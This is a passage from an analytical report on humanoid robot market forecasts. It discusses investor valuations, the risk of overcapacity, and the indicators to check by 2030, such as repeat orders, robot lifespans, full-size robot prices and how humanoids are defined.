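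Buyers may also choose robots that aren't humanoid. Citi's *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) warns that the human shape may not suit many uses, partly because of limited battery power and dexterity. Legs add little in a warehouse with a flat floor. If buyers prefer other designs, AI and cheap components could create a very large robot market while the humanoid forecasts still prove wrong.

Investors have already paid for much of the expected success. The American company Figure raised money at a valuation of $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026). That valuation exceeded both Goldman's forecast for global humanoid sales in 2035 and the stock market value of Fanuc, which has over a million industrial robots installed. More than 50 companies were building humanoids by January 2026. After a research trip to Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley warned of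 excessive competition and a long-term risk of overcapacity, which would hurt the revenue forecasts more than the forecasts of robot numbers.

The evidence that humanoids will become cheap is therefore stronger than the evidence that they will become useful. If AI soon makes them useful, falling costs could make even the larger forecasts of robot numbers possible, but factories will not buy robots that drop things, even at $10,000 each.

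### What to look for by 2030

Total shipments in 2030 will show which forecasts for that year were right, but not how large the market will be in 2050. Early sales are a very poor guide to a product's peak sales, and the current total includes many robots that do no regular work. If manufacturers sell 500,000 humanoids in 2030, factories and warehouses will get 90,000 at their current 18 percent share, or 360,000 at the 72 percent share that Counterpoint expects for 2027. The higher number would be much better evidence for Morgan Stanley's model, in which most robots work for businesses.

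Repeat orders would help separate trials from real demand. A car maker may buy 50 robots to learn about them or to please investors, but it is unlikely to buy another 500 unless the first ones saved money. Morgan Stanley also suggests watching how many productive hours the robots work and how efficient they are compared with people. A manufacturer's delivery target is weaker evidence. According to Counterpoint, UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells mainly to factories, had by August raised its 2026 target for industrial robots to 5,000. By November, Morgan Stanley gave the target as around 4,000 industrial and commercial deliveries, though the two figures may not cover the same models.

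By 2030 the robots sold in 2025 and 2026 will be four or five years old. Morgan Stanley's revenue forecast implies that a robot lasts at least five or six years, which will look reasonable if most of these are still working. If owners have scrapped them because they broke or became obsolete, manufacturers may sell more replacements, but each hour of a robot's work will cost more and fewer businesses will want robots.

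Small entertainment models pull down the average price of humanoid robots, so the price of a full-sized robot that can do a factory job should be tracked separately. Morgan Stanley's figure of $150,000 for rich countries in 2028 will be the first of its price assumptions that can be checked against actual prices. A much lower price would make the forecasts of robot numbers more likely to prove right than the revenue forecasts.

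Anyone scoring these forecasts will also need to decide what counts as a humanoid. Morgan Stanley describes a robot with arms, legs and hands, but manufacturers that Counterpoint ranks as humanoid makers also sell machines with two arms on a wheeled base. If wheeled machines become the usual design for factories, counting them could make the number of humanoids in 2030 several times higher.
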